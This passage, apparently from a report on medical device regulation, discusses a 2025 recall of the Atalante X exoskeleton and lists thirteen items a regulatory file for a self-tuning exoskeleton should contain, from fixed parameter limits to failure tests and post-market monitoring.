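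Even when a fault is clear, its cause can be hard to determine. In April 2025, Wandercraft warned that Atalante X could lose its sideways balance and let a patient fall. The FDA's recall entry, *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025), covers three devices in Pennsylvania and New York and lists the cause as use error. Wandercraft strengthened its training and, in the meantime, told operators to keep at least one hand on the handles. If software had chosen the settings, investigators would also have needed to determine whether the operator made a mistake or the software made the device harder to hold.

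The maker can answer that only if the device records everything a tuning study would, plus the measured load and the reason for each choice. If several users develop sores after an update, the maker should be able to return every device to the earlier version the same day and lower the torque on each one until someone has checked the user's skin.

### What the file for a self-tuning device should contain

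Regulators don't have a single checklist for this kind of device, so the following list combines their general requirements with the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

1. The intended users, including whether they must be able to feel the load, and the people and places the maker excludes.
2. The range of every adjustable parameter, the outer limits and test results showing that the tuning software can't change them, even when it fails.
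3. Pressure under the straps and loads on the joints at the strongest permitted settings, measured on people or models with different body shapes, with the straps both loose and tight.
4. The complete tuning rule, in as much detail as a study protocol would give, with the exact questions and the response to a complaint.
5. Results of the simulations that an ethics committee should ask for, repeated with the version of the software that the maker will sell.
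6. Results from real users, starting with the first exposure and including people who dropped out. The file should count stumbles, stops and skin marks, with checks for at least three days after a session, and give the highest injury rate that the data leave open.
7. A comparison with a therapist who raises the torque by hand in small steps. If the software finds no better settings and causes no fewer bad exposures, the added complexity is hard to justify.
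8. Repeat tests of learned limits on another day, with the device refitted.
9. Tests with a lost sensor signal, frozen software and a power failure, including how long the device takes to reach a safe state and whether the user could fall on the way.
10. Usability tests in which users and companions stop the device and get out of it in an emergency, with an explanation of every failure.
11. The events that cancel a learned limit, and the setting to which the device then returns.
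12. A plan for monitoring devices after sale, with the complaint and injury rates at which the maker will pause tuning or withdraw an update.
13. A list of planned software changes and the tests each one must pass, along with the changes that will always require a new review.
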